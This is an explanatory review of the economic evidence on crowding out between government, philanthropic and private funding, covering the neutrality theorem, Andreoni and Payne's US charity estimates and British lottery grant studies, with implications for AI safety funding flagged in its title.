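# Crowding out between philanthropic, government and private research funding: the economic evidence and what it implies for AI safety

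## What crowding out is and how economists measure it

Crowding out happens when one funder's spending on something causes another funder to spend less on it. If a city starts paying a food bank's rent and the food bank's donors then give less because of it, the city's money has crowded out theirs. Crowding in is the reverse: one funder's spending causes another to spend more, as when donors take a public grant as a sign that a charity is worth supporting. Economists have estimated both effects since the 1970s, mainly because they determine how much a dollar of public spending adds to the total spent on a cause. They also determine how much a foundation adds when it enters a field that others already fund, such as AI safety, where a few large donors and fast-moving commercial laboratories dominate.

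Economists usually measure crowding out by the displacement rate, the dollars of other funding lost per extra dollar given. If a grant of $1 million leads other funders to withdraw $300,000, the rate is 0.3 and the recipient ends up $700,000 better off. A rate of 1 is full crowding out, and 0 is none. A negative rate is crowding in. At −0.2, a dollar of new money leaves the recipient with $1.20 more. Many studies give percentages instead, and crowding out of 75 per cent is a displacement rate of 0.75.

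The evidence covers four pairings of funders, but most of it concerns how private donors respond when a charity or university wins public money. A smaller body of work studies government funding of companies. A defence contract, for example, may replace research that the firm would have paid for anyway, or lead the firm to pay for more. University science can have either effect on corporate research too, because it produces knowledge spillovers, which are benefits that one organisation's research brings to others who did not pay for it. Donors can also affect government funding. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) cites studies of American higher education in which private giving led governments to cut their subsidies. It describes research on how other kinds of funder affect one another as rare, which would include research on how one donor affects another. An exception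 is *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002), which followed 125 American relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. It found little sign that gifts to one organisation fell when others with similar programmes spent more.

### The neutrality result

The theory starts from an extreme prediction by Warr (1982), who argued in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* that if a government taxes donors and gives the money to the people they already help, the donors will cut their gifts by "exactly a dollar for every dollar" transferred. Russell Roberts reached the same conclusion in 1984, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalized it in *On the private provision of public goods*, in the form economists now teach.

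The reasoning assumes pure altruism, meaning that donors care only about how much of a good is provided in total, not who pays for it. Suppose a donor gives $100 to a shelter, and the government then taxes her $30 and gives it to the same shelter. If she cuts her gift to $70, she and the shelter each have as much money as before. She chose that outcome before the tax, so she chooses it again. If every donor does the same, the government's contribution replaces an equal amount of donations and the shelter's total funding stays the same.

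*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) makes this precise with a short proof. Each donor divides an income y between private consumption and a gift g. At her preferred division, her private consumption depends only on prices, her own tastes and the total G that the cause receives. Her budget is therefore y − g = f(G), where f can differ between donors. Summing over all donors, total income minus G equals the sum of the f's. This equation contains only total income, so G does not depend on how income is divided among the donors. A tax-financed grant also leaves G unchanged. If the government takes T from the donors and gives it to the cause, the donors' income falls by T, but so does the amount they must give to reach any particular G.

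This result requires donors to be pure altruists, take one another's gifts as given and know what the government is doing. The simplest version also assumes that the tax is a lump sum, so nobody can change their tax bill by behaving differently, and that the prices of other goods don't change. Donors may support different causes, as long as someone's giving links those causes. For example, if one person gives to a museum and another to a hospital, a third who gives to both can shift her giving between them to make the adjustment.

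Two of the conditions fail often enough to matter a great deal. The first is that everyone who pays the tax must already be a donor. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature, stress that neutrality holds only for redistribution among contributors. A person who gives nothing has no gift to cut, so she cannot offset the tax. The second condition is that no one's tax may exceed her gift. A donor who gives $20 and pays $30 in tax can offset only $20 of it. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, argue that this limit matters in practice. In a large economy, voluntary gifts fall far short of the best level of provision, so any government that tried to reach that level would have to tax some people well beyond what they give.

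Few economists think full crowding out describes real giving. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, extended the neutrality results and concluded that the assumption of pure altruism had "untenable implications". One such implication, which Andreoni derived in 1988, is that the share of people who give should shrink towards zero as the population grows. This is hard to reconcile with the large number of people who donate to charities such as the American Red Cross. Economists still use full crowding out as a benchmark, and laboratory results come closer to it than one might expect.

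Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis under conditions meant to favour it. Students played in groups of three. Each had seven tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot, with payoffs arranged so that the predicted choice was three. In the taxed version, two tokens from each player went into the pot automatically, so full crowding out would mean that each player gave one more voluntarily, for the same total of three. Counting the tax, the taxed players put in 0.57 tokens more than the untaxed ones. They had therefore reduced their voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens in response to the two-token tax, a displacement rate of about 0.72. In the last round of each four-round game, the rate was 0.84. Across experiments of this kind, de Wit and colleagues report an average of 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence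 interval from 0.58 to 0.70. They doubt how well that average applies outside the laboratory, since laboratory players see the tax plainly and have very few fellow donors, while most people know little about what governments give to charities.

### A worked example

Funding a cause by taxing its own donors is a special case. New money often comes from outside the group of donors being studied, such as from a foreign government, a lottery or a newly rich philanthropist. Even pure altruists do not fully offset this outside money, because it leaves them richer overall.

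Suppose that n identical donors each have a budget w to split between one cause and everything else they care about. Each puts a weight a on the cause and 1 − a on the rest. Utility is logarithmic, so a further dollar on either side is worth less the more that side already has. A donor who gives g maximises

a·ln(G) + (1 − a)·ln(w − g)

where G is everyone's gifts plus M dollars of outside money. She stops giving at the point where one more dollar is worth the same on either side:

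a/G = (1 − a)/(w − g)

Each donor therefore keeps back w − g = G(1 − a)/a for everything else. The n gifts together come to G − M, so adding up the budgets gives nw − (G − M) = nG(1 − a)/a. Solving for the total,

G = a(nw + M) / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − a))

An extra outside dollar raises G by a/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − a)). The donors withdraw the remainder of the dollar:

displacement rate = n(1 − a) / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − a))

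The general crowding-out formula that Ribar and Wilhelm derive reduces to this one when donors are pure altruists of this kind.

With a = 0.5, the crowding-out rate is 0.50 for one donor and 0.83 for five. With a = 0.1, it is 0.90 for one donor and 0.98 for five. Adding donors raises the rate because each one offsets part of the increase that remains after the others have cut back. A lower weight a also raises it, because a donor who cares mostly about other things responds to an outside dollar by moving more of their own money to those things.

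For example, if five donors each have $10 million and a = 0.5, each gives $1.67 million without outside funding, and the cause receives $8.33 million. If an outsider adds $3 million, each donor gives $500,000 less. Their total gifts fall by $2.5 million, a crowding-out rate of 0.83, and the cause receives $8.83 million, only $500,000 more than before. If the government had instead raised the $3 million by taxing each of the five donors $600,000, each would have given $600,000 less and the cause would have gained nothing. If it had taxed people who never gave to the cause, the $3 million would have been outside money for the five donors, and the rate would again have been 0.83.

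The formula holds only while every donor still gives something. In this example, the donors stop giving when outside money reaches $10 million, so any further outside money displaces nothing. An outsider who spent $20 million would displace all $8.33 million of gifts, an average crowding-out rate of 0.42. A very large entrant can therefore have a lower average rate than a small one, even though it displaces all other giving.

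This example is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes logarithmic utility for convenience, real donors differ in wealth and taste, and nobody can determine the weight a from a foundation's accounts. It does show that pure altruism alone, with no tax on the donors, can produce almost any crowding-out rate from near zero to near one.

### What moves the rate

The best-known departure from the model is warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. Andreoni (1990) added it to the standard theory in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, building on a paper from the year before. For a donor who feels warm glow, someone else's dollar is an imperfect substitute for her own, so she cuts her gift by less. If each of the five donors above would individually withdraw 20 cents for every outside dollar instead of 50, the group's rate in Ribar and Wilhelm's formula falls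 from 0.83 to 0.56. Ribar and Wilhelm also show that with warm glow, adding donors can reduce crowding out rather than increase it. As donors multiply, others supply more of the total, so each donor cares less about adding to it and gives mainly for the warm glow. Under the preferences economists usually assume, crowding out then approaches zero as the number of donors grows very large. That would explain why experiments on groups of three students find a lot of crowding out, while studies of mass charities often find little. A cause with a handful of donors is more like the experiments in this respect.

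Donations can also fall because a charity cuts its own fundraising after it receives a grant, which is called a fundraising response. The NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary of work by Andreoni and others for the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, explains why a charity might do this. Many managers set a target for the year and largely stop asking for donations once they reach it, even where another dollar of fundraising would bring in more than a dollar. Rating agencies also discourage fundraising by marking charities down for high fundraising costs. Donations then fall even though donors have not changed their minds about giving, and in American data this accounts for most of the measured crowding out. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, models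 charities that compete for the same donors and finds that a grant can lead the recipient to either raise or lower its fundraising.

Donors rarely know how good a charity is, so a large grant from a funder that has examined its accounts can also give them useful information. This pushes towards crowding in, especially for little-known organisations. De Wit and colleagues cite work by Garth Heutel in which the link between government grants and donations is more strongly positive among younger charities. But the signal works only if donors notice it, and there is evidence that they know little about who else funds a charity. Donors may also read corporate money as a sign of corporate influence and stay away.

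Start-up costs create a different problem. Imagine a laboratory that needs $10 million before it can open, and donors who can each give at most $2 million. If each expects the others not to give, none has reason to give, and the laboratory never opens although all of them want it. According to the NBER summary, fundraisers' rule of thumb for a building campaign is to collect about 30 per cent of the goal from a few large donors before announcing it. A government grant can also serve as seed funding, which is early money that covers start-up costs or signals quality and so may attract later funders. The smaller winners of British lottery grants seem to have benefited in this way. But a grant that pays for the whole building leaves donors with nothing to complete, and may replace their donations.

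New money can also raise the price of scarce inputs, such as the pay of scientists with rare training. Suppose that a field has 100 specialists on $100,000 a year, that existing funders pay all of them, and that nobody else can do the work. A new funder brings $1 million. Pay rises to $110,000, and the existing funders' $10 million now employs only about 91 people. No one has cut a budget, so the displacement rate in dollars is zero, but the field does no more work than before. Price effects also undermine the neutrality theorem, because *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a paper from the Canadian research centre CIRANO, shows that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring how their own gifts affect relative prices. Of the five forces, a study of donations alone is most likely to miss this one.

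### Where the displaced money goes

The five donors in the example spent the $2.5 million they withdrew on other things, so how much was lost depends on how valuable those things were. Let d be the displacement rate, and let v be the value to the outside funder of a dollar in the donors' next-best use, relative to a dollar spent on the cause. An outside dollar is then worth (1 − d) + dv. With d at 0.83, that comes to 0.17 if the donors' alternative is worthless, 0.58 if it is half as good as the cause, and 0.92 if it is nine-tenths as good. A high displacement rate may therefore lose little value when the displaced donor is a foundation with a good second choice, but it loses much more when the money goes back into a household's current account.

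There is some evidence that donors move to other causes. De Wit and colleagues report comparisons between countries in which higher welfare spending is associated with a larger share of giving going to what they call "expressive" organisations, but not with less giving overall. The IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review for policymakers, describes a similar pattern across 19 countries, with people giving more in other fields where governments spend more on core welfare services. Countries differ in many ways besides their welfare budgets, so these comparisons are only suggestive. A study that counts only gifts to one charity cannot distinguish donations redirected to other causes from donations lost altogether.

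### Separating cause from coincidence

Checking whether gifts fall as grants rise gives a poor estimate of the displacement rate, because the two can be related for other reasons. After an earthquake, both the government and the public send money to the Red Cross. A simple comparison would suggest that grants attract gifts, when the earthquake caused both. A charity's good reputation has the same effect because it appeals to both officials and donors. The bias can also run the other way. If governments steer money towards organisations that donors have deserted, grants will appear to displace gifts.

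Ignoring factors that affect both government grants and private donations can cause large errors in estimates of crowding out. In *Does the Government Crowd Out Private Donations?*, Payne (1998) found with a simple regression that an extra dollar of government money left donations to the average non-profit effectively unchanged. After accounting for these common factors, Payne estimated that each extra dollar reduced donations by about 50 cents.

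Payne used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts funding for reasons unrelated to the outcome, to separate cause from correlation. The researcher measures how donations respond to only the part of the funding that moves with the instrument. A good instrument must move funding appreciably and affect donations only through that funding. Data can confirm the first condition, but the second rests largely on argument. The IZA World of Labor review gives an example from nineteenth-century Britain, where counties near London paid more generous poor relief to keep labourers from leaving. With distance from London as the instrument for the generosity of relief, relief and charitable income still rose together. But distance from London surely tracked a county's wealth as well, and rich counties give more. The study includes several checks against that sort of objection, and the credibility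 of its result depends on them.

Another method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in a group that received funding with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose charities that won a £100,000 grant saw their other income rise from £500,000 to £520,000, while comparable charities that applied and lost went from £480,000 to £530,000. The winners' other income grew by £20,000 and the losers' by £50,000. If the winners would otherwise have grown as the losers did, the grant cost them £30,000 of other income, a displacement rate of 0.3. Someone looking only at the winners would have seen a rise and called it crowding in. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the grant, so careful researchers check whether they were moving in parallel beforehand. Even if they were, something else may have affected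 the winners' other income in the same year.

Even a sound estimate of crowding out can mislead if it is in the wrong units. Many studies, especially of research spending, report an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity for each one per cent change in another. The displacement rate equals the elasticity multiplied by the ratio of the other funding to the funding given, with the sign reversed. Suppose the elasticity is −0.1, grants are $100 million and donations are $500 million. A one per cent rise in grants is $1 million, and it reduces donations by 0.1 per cent, or $500,000, so the displacement rate is 0.5. If donations are only $50 million, the same elasticity gives a rate of 0.05.

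Percentage falls in donations also need to be converted into dollars lost per dollar of public funding. The IZA World of Labor review reports that donations to education fell by 8 per cent in American states that put lottery revenue into schools, and it calls this a small crowding-out effect. That may be right, but it depends on the totals for donations and lottery funding. If donations were $1 billion, an 8 per cent fall would be $80 million. The crowding-out rate would then be 0.04 if the lottery provided $2 billion, but 0.8 if it provided $100 million.

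## Government grants to American social-service charities

American charities above a modest size, other than religious ones, must file a tax return that lists their donations, government grants and fundraising spending, so economists can follow all three in the same organisation from year to year. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) used these returns to estimate that social-service charities lose about 75 cents in donations for every extra dollar of grants. It attributed nearly all of the loss to charities cutting back their own fundraising, and almost none to donors reacting to the grant. The evidence that grants reduce donations to these charities is stronger than the evidence on how much of the loss comes from reduced fundraising rather than from donors' reactions.

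### From one cent to fifty

The work began with Payne's 1998 study of 430 shelters, food banks, family agencies and similar organisations in 28 states. It covers 1982 to 1992, which included steep cuts in government grants to non-profits. In a simple regression, each dollar of grants was associated with a loss of only about one cent in private donations. Comparing each charity only with itself over time made no difference to the estimate, while allowing for local shocks, such as a factory closing, raised it to about three cents.

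Payne's instrument was government payments to individuals in each state, such as pensions, medical benefits, food stamps and unemployment insurance. These payments reflect public spending on needs similar to those the charities serve, so they should move with grants. The estimated loss rose to 53 cents per dollar, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 94 cents. Adding government payments to non-profits as further instruments gave estimates between 41 and 58 cents.

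The instrument predicts grants poorly, however. The F-statistic compares an instrument's explanatory power with what chance alone would produce. Economists usually want a value of at least 10, and Payne's was 2.19. A weak instrument tends to pull the estimate towards the uninstrumented one, so the true loss could be larger than 53 cents, but it also makes the confidence interval unreliable. The method could also overstate the loss. If more families receive food stamps, donors may decide that the local food bank needs less, whatever grants it has won, and the estimate would wrongly count the fall in gifts as an effect of the grants.

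### What managers do with a grant

Andreoni and Payne (2003), in *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, dropped Payne's earlier assumption that charities passively receive money. In their model, people give only when asked, and each charity decides how many households to ask. A donor who hears from several charities gives to the one closest to her tastes. If donors care about a charity's total funding, a grant reduces what each request raises, so fewer requests are worth their cost. Managers who dislike asking for money will cut back further, and may cut back even if donors give purely for warm glow and ignore the grant.

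Andreoni and Payne tested this on the tax returns of 534 social-service charities and 233 arts organisations from 1982 to 1998. In a simple regression, an extra $1,000 of grants was associated with $7 more fundraising by the social-service charities. When they used an instrumental variable, the same $1,000 reduced fundraising by $54 at the social-service charities and by $265 at the arts organisations. For a charity with an average grant, these estimates imply that fundraising falls by about a third in social services and a half in the arts. The social-service reduction included $19 less in fees to professional fundraisers and $11 less in pay for fundraising staff below officer level.

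The instrument was the amount that the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research, gave to universities in the same state a year earlier. Its F-statistic for the social-service charities was 5.75, higher than Payne's but still low. Andreoni and Payne note that states with a lot of medical research may have more highly educated residents, who may be readier to support the arts. Charities there might fundraise differently for that reason alone. The arts result held up well when they varied the sample, but the social-service result did not. Without 47 environmental groups, the social-service estimate was still negative but too imprecise to be useful. On the other hand, some charities record the cost of applying for and administering grants as fundraising, which would hide part of any real reduction in fundraising.

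### The accounts of a $1,000 grant

The 2011 study examines the two questions together, using 39,769 annual returns from 8,062 charities between 1985 and 2002. More than half of the charities provide general human services, and the rest work on housing, food, employment, crime and community improvement. The average charity received $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising. Complete records begin only in 1998, so the average charity has about five returns in the data.

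Andreoni and Payne estimated three equations, in which D is a charity's donations in a year, G its government grants and F its fundraising spending:

D = A·G + controls

D = B·F + controls

F = C·G + controls

The controls include a separate constant for each charity, so the estimates compare each charity with itself in other years. They also include the state's income, population, politics and welfare spending. A is the total change in donations for each dollar of grants, B is the donations brought in by each dollar spent on fundraising, and C is the change in fundraising spending for each dollar of grants. A dollar of grants changes donations by B × C through fundraising, and the rest of the total, A − B × C, is the donors' own reaction.

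Andreoni and Payne needed instruments for both grants and fundraising. For grants, they used the seniority of the state's members of the House of Representatives, measured by the Democrats' total years of service and by the gap in total years between the party with more seats and the other party. For fundraising, they used the charity's liabilities and its spending on premises and utilities, because rising bills give a charity reason to ask for more money but donors seldom know about them.

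The estimates were −0.757 for A, 5.644 for B and −0.141 for C. A charity that receives an extra $1,000 in grants cuts its fundraising by $141, which costs it about $798 in donations. Donors' own reaction adds $41. Total donations fall by $757, but the charity also saves $141 on fundraising, so it ends up with about $385 more to spend. The paper's introduction reaches the same conclusion with slightly different amounts, which do not match its tables: $45 more in direct gifts, $137 less fundraising, $772 in donations lost through that reduction, $727 lost in all and a net gain of $410.

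Donors here did not themselves cut their giving in response to the grant, although the pure altruists of the neutrality theorem would have cut theirs by most of its value. These donors may not have known about the grant, or they may have taken it as a sign of the charity's quality. Andreoni and Payne also suggest that the grant may have let the charity grow and reach more people.

The managers gave up $798 in donations to save $141. Managers trying to raise as much as possible would not do this, but managers who stop once they reach a yearly target might, particularly as they cannot legally keep any surplus.

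If managers cause the loss, a condition on the grant could prevent most of it. A charity required to keep its fundraising at the old level would give up the $141 saving but keep the $798 in donations, so a $1,000 grant would leave it with $1,041 more to spend instead of $385. A government could also require the charity to raise a matching amount from donors. Neither condition would help much if donors were reacting to the grant itself, because the charity would have to make up for gifts that people no longer wanted to give.

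Such rules might help charities as a whole less than they help the one that receives the grant. Some of the money a charity raises would otherwise have gone to other charities, though Andreoni and Payne knew of no estimate of how much. If it were half, the whole sector would lose only about $380 when one charity loses $757, and some of the donations that a rule preserved for that charity would come at the expense of others.

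### How far to trust the estimates

The instruments for fundraising are reasonably strong, with an F-statistic of 17.47, but those for grants are weaker, at 7.13. Andreoni and Payne used an estimation method that performs better with weak instruments, and two other methods gave nearly identical answers. The result is still imprecise. The standard error on the total implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the displacement rate from about 0.18 to 1.34, which excludes zero but includes full displacement.

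The instruments for grants also work in an unexpected direction. Each additional year of Democratic seniority was associated with about $3,600 less in grants to the average charity, although one would expect senior politicians to bring more money home. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may secure money that goes directly to individuals or government programmes instead of to charities. If so, those programmes might affect donations by reducing need, the same objection that applies to Payne's instrument. The controls for state spending on Medicare, Medicaid and income support reduce this problem but do not remove it.

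The sample is also selective. Andreoni and Payne started with 41,442 charities and dropped 27,630 that never reported at least one of donations, grants or fundraising. Excluding charities that never fundraise makes sense because they have no fundraising to cut, but it means that the loss of 75 cents is an estimate for charities that do ask for money. At a charity that doesn't, grants can affect donations only through donors' own reaction, which the study estimates is close to zero. Andreoni and Payne also dropped 3,950 charities that reported fundraising in only one year, and they acknowledge that this choice changed the main results considerably.

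Their checks on different samples show that the mix of charities also matters. A negative number in the third column means that donors gave more.

| Sample | Total displacement rate | Part due to donors | Part due to less fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| Without crime and legal charities | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Without food charities | 0.57 | −0.18 | 0.75 |
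| Without community-improvement charities | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| With charities that never won a grant | 1.23 | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| With environmental charities | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| With youth-development charities | 1.24 | 0.14 | 1.11 |

Rates this far above one are hard to believe. With environmental charities included, a grant would leave the average recipient with less money, even after savings on fundraising. The 2003 model rules this out, because a manager willing to accept less money in return for less fundraising could have made that choice before the grant arrived. Both rates fall below one when a few hundred organisations are removed. The rate for the sample with environmental charities drops to 0.72 without 368 natural-resource groups, and the rate for the sample with youth charities drops to 0.81 without 524 boys' and girls' clubs. The differences between the main total and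 the others in the table could all be due to chance, partly because all the totals are so imprecise.

Economists have been most suspicious of the return of $5.64 on a dollar of fundraising, because they expect an organisation to keep spending until the last dollar spent raises about a dollar. Andreoni and Payne reply that the figure matches professional practice. A standard handbook tells charities to expect between $3 and $10, depending on the method, and one rating agency treats about $3 as the minimum for a well-run charity. But those benchmarks are averages over all of a charity's fundraising, while the calculation requires the return on the last dollar, which should be lower.

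The estimated return to fundraising may be too high. A growing charity will often borrow and move to larger premises, and its growth may also attract donations, which the method would credit to fundraising. The division of the loss depends heavily on this estimate. If the true return were $3 and the other estimates were right, reduced fundraising would account for $423 of the lost $757 and donors for the other $334.

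Under-reporting of fundraising costs is less of a threat to the division than it looks. If every charity reports only half of its true costs, the measured return per dollar is twice the true return, but the measured cut in fundraising is half the true cut, so the errors cancel when the two figures are multiplied.

The estimated split between donors' own reaction and reduced fundraising was very different in an earlier draft of the same study, Andreoni and Payne (2008), *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market*. That draft used a sample of 3,077 charities with at least five years of returns each, and its seniority measures were local instead of statewide. In its estimates, a $1,000 grant reduced donations by $558, of which $178 came from donors' own reaction and $381 from reduced fundraising. Donors' reaction therefore accounted for about a third of the loss in the 2008 version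 and none of it in the 2011 version. In both versions, reduced fundraising accounts for most of the loss, and donations fall by more than half the amount of the grant.

Canadian data support the emphasis on fundraising. In a later study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, described in Andreoni's NBER summary, Andreoni and Payne found a displacement rate close to one, with fundraising accounting for 64 per cent of the displacement. The records separate direct gifts from money raised at events such as gala dinners. After a grant, direct gifts from individuals rose, and the whole fall in individual giving came from events, as one would expect if charities had held fewer of them.

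### Laboratory subjects and real donors

A displacement rate of 0.75 is high for this literature. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations*, found that about two-thirds of estimates are negative, meaning donations are lower where government support is higher, and one-third are positive. A study's method affects its estimate more than almost anything else. The average displacement rate in experiments is 0.64, as already mentioned, while in other data an extra dollar of government support was associated with a 6-cent increase in donations.

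That 6 cents is not a good estimate of the effect of a grant, because it averages across studies that used different methods, and Payne's results show how much the choice of method can matter. Bias in the field studies therefore probably explains some of the gap between laboratory and field results. Even so, the IZA World of Labor review finds that the few British and American studies using instrumental variables mostly report small effects, and that those reporting large effects attribute them to fundraising.

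The rest of the gap has to do with what people know. In one of the first experiments of this kind, described in the IZA World of Labor review, each participant divided money with an anonymous partner. Some started with $18 while the partner had $2, and others with $15 while the partner had $5. The second version is like the first with a $3 tax that goes straight to the partner. A participant who cares only about the final division, and would have given at least $3 in the first version, should give exactly $3 less in the second. She can work this out because the instructions tell her how much each person has.

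To adjust her gift to a change in government funding, a donor to a homeless shelter would need to know, before she gives, how much the government gave it this year and last. The shelter's tax return eventually becomes public, but often too late. In a survey by Horne, Johnson and Van Slyke in 2005, most donors did not know how much government money charities received, and their guesses were far off.

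Newspapers do little to inform donors about changes in government funding. In *Heterogeneity in Crowding-Out*, De Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou matched a Dutch household survey to the finances and press coverage of 19 large charities between 2002 and 2014. Government support for the Dutch Red Cross rose until 2008, fell until 2010 and then recovered, but seven national newspapers mentioned none of these changes. They did report planned cuts in 2003, which the Red Cross escaped. The Salvation Army's public funding grew steadily while the papers wrote about grants it had lost. Only the aid charity Oxfam Novib had large cuts that the press covered widely, and its donations fell in the following years instead of rising to replace the money.

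Across all 19 charities in the Dutch study, an extra euro of government support per household went with a fall of 9 cents in what a donor gave, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall was clearer for health, social-service and nature charities. Graduates gave less when newspapers ran more articles about a charity's public funding, which fits the idea that donors respond to government support if they know about it. The American study of lotteries and school donations also fits this idea, since giving fell partly because some states advertised that lottery money went to education. The Dutch study did not find that charities fundraise less when public support rises; if anything, they spent more on fundraising. But it used no instrumental variable, and Andreoni and Payne's American data gave the same misleading impression when analysed without one.

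The laboratory average of 0.64 is within the range of the American estimates, 0.53 to 0.76, but they measure different things, so neither confirms the other. The experiments have no fundraisers, so all the displacement comes from informed donors. In the American data, nearly all of it seems to come from managers cutting back on fundraising, while donors hardly react. To predict how a grant will affect other donations, a funder therefore needs to know whether other donors will notice it and whether the recipient will stop asking them for money.

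### The grant cuts of 2025

If these estimates also work in reverse, a charity that loses a $1,000 grant should spend $141 more on fundraising and recover $757 in donations. Many charities lost grants in the federal spending cuts of 2025. *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (Faulk and Kim, 2025), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,737 service charities. Faulk and Kim ran it with the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, between April and June of that year. About a third of the charities had their government funding disrupted in the first half of the year. Of all those surveyed, 21 per cent had lost a grant or contract, 27 per cent had faced a delay or freeze, and 6 per cent had been ordered to stop work.

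Of the affected charities, 29 per cent had already cut staff and 21 per cent were serving fewer people. Donors had evidently not replaced the money within a few months, at least for these charities. The survey did not measure how donations changed afterwards, so it provides no displacement rate, and it was too early to detect a recovery that takes a year or two. Faulk and Kim expected the full effect on budgets to emerge only in 2026 or later, partly because the tax authorities take years to publish complete returns.

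The recovery may be weaker than the 2011 estimates imply. Fundraising takes staff and money, and a charity that has just lost a grant may have neither. De Wit and colleagues cite a German study by Schubert and Boenigk in which falling government support began a cycle of decline, as charities found it increasingly hard to raise income. Even before the cuts, more than half of the American charity leaders surveyed in late 2024 were worried about money, and many reported lower donations and tougher competition for grants.

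The estimates also describe what happens when one charity's grants change relative to those of others. When thousands of charities lose grants together, they all approach the same donors, and in Andreoni and Payne's model one charity's appeal reduces the donations another raises. Government funding for American non-profits is about three times total foundation funding, so foundations would have to increase their giving by about 30 per cent to replace a 10 per cent cut.

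## Lottery grants to British charities

Britain's National Lottery gives good causes 28 pence of every pound spent on tickets. The fund that ran its largest grant programme for charities kept records of both successful and rejected applicants. In *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) compared the two groups and found that grants to small charities displaced little or no other income over five years, whereas the American estimates put the loss at about 75 cents of donations per dollar of grants.

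### Winners, losers and borderline cases

The programme, Grants for Large Projects, took applications from any charity seeking at least £60,000. The average award was about £151,000, which the fund could pay out over three years. Andreoni and colleagues had usable records for 5,071 applications, decided at 181 committee meetings between September 2002 and February 2006. About 61 per cent of these applications succeeded. Most applications were for a new activity, such as a volunteer bureau for a town or a receptionist to cut waiting times at an advice centre.

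Assessors interviewed each applicant by telephone and scored the project on seven criteria, including its budget, its management and the need for it. A committee then decided which projects to fund. High scores improved a charity's chances, but no single cutoff separated winners from losers. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013), an earlier draft, gives two reasons: committees were told to spread money fairly across charities of different sizes, missions and places, and their budgets depended on expected lottery revenue. The success rate was 46 per cent in 2004 and 70 per cent in 2005.

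The study uses difference-in-differences to compare charities that won grants with those that applied and lost. Its main weakness is that committees may have picked charities that were about to grow anyway. Winners and losers had grown at similar rates before the decision, which makes this less likely, but committees might still have spotted promise that past accounts did not show.

Andreoni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on two sets of borderline applications. One set contains the applications that scored between the lowest winner and the highest loser at each meeting. The committee could have funded or rejected any of these, and probably decided many of them on grounds such as geographical balance. The set includes about 60 per cent of all applications, but the average scores of its winners and losers were close, at 4.80 and 4.67, compared with 5.01 and 4.25 in the full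 sample.

The other set compares applications across meetings. It keeps winners that scored below the average for all winners, and losers that scored above it. These winners mostly faced little competition at their meetings, while these losers mostly faced a lot. The losers had better applications, scoring 5.31 on average against the winners' 4.46. If good applications come from charities that would grow anyway, the full sample will exaggerate the benefit of a grant and this set will understate it. The estimates were almost identical. Winning raised yearly income by 0.22 log points (about 25 per cent) in the full sample, 0.23 in the within-meeting set and 0.21 in the across-meeting set. Favouritism towards promising charities seems unlikely to produce that agreement.

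### Results by size of charity

The average combines very different results for small and large charities. The last column gives the change in log points, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Charity's yearly income | Median income before the grant | Median grant | Change in yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £100,000 (small) | £54,000 | £120,000 | 0.40 (0.31 to 0.50) |
| £100,000 to £1 million (medium) | £279,000 | £140,000 | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.23) |
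| £1 million to £5 million (large) | £2.1 million | £166,000 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.12) |
| Over £5 million (major) | £26.6 million | £140,000 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.03) |

Income rose by about 50 per cent at small charities and 20 per cent at medium ones, which rules out full crowding out for both groups. Partial crowding out is still possible, because the higher income includes the grant itself.

The study provides very little evidence about charities with incomes above £1 million. A typical grant to a large charity, spread over three years, adds less than 3 per cent to its yearly income, and the confidence interval is several times wider than that. For a major charity, the grant adds about 0.2 per cent. The earlier draft treated the results for these biggest charities as a sign that they substitute one source of income for another, but the data could not have detected a grant of this size even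 if it displaced no other income.

Winning may also have helped charities survive. With controls for size, type and score, winners were about 27 per cent less likely at any given time to stop filing accounts for good, which often means that a charity has closed. If the grants kept some charities open, the income results understate their benefit, because unsuccessful applicants that closed drop out of the comparison and the healthier ones remain.

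### Income per pound of grant

Andreoni and colleagues distinguished partial crowding out from crowding in by estimating how much a charity's total income rose for each pound awarded. A rise of £1 means the grant displaced no other income, and a larger rise means crowding in. They first counted income in the year of the decision and the following two years, when the fund was paying the grant, and then extended the period by two years.

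| Sample | Extra income over three years | Extra income over five years | 95 per cent interval, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all applications | £0.88 | £1.00 | £0.71 to £1.30 |
| Small, borderline within meetings | £0.87 | £0.97 | £0.57 to £1.37 |
| Small, borderline across meetings | £0.80 | £1.03 | £0.58 to £1.48 |
| Medium, all applications | £0.93 | £1.64 | £0.93 to £2.36 |
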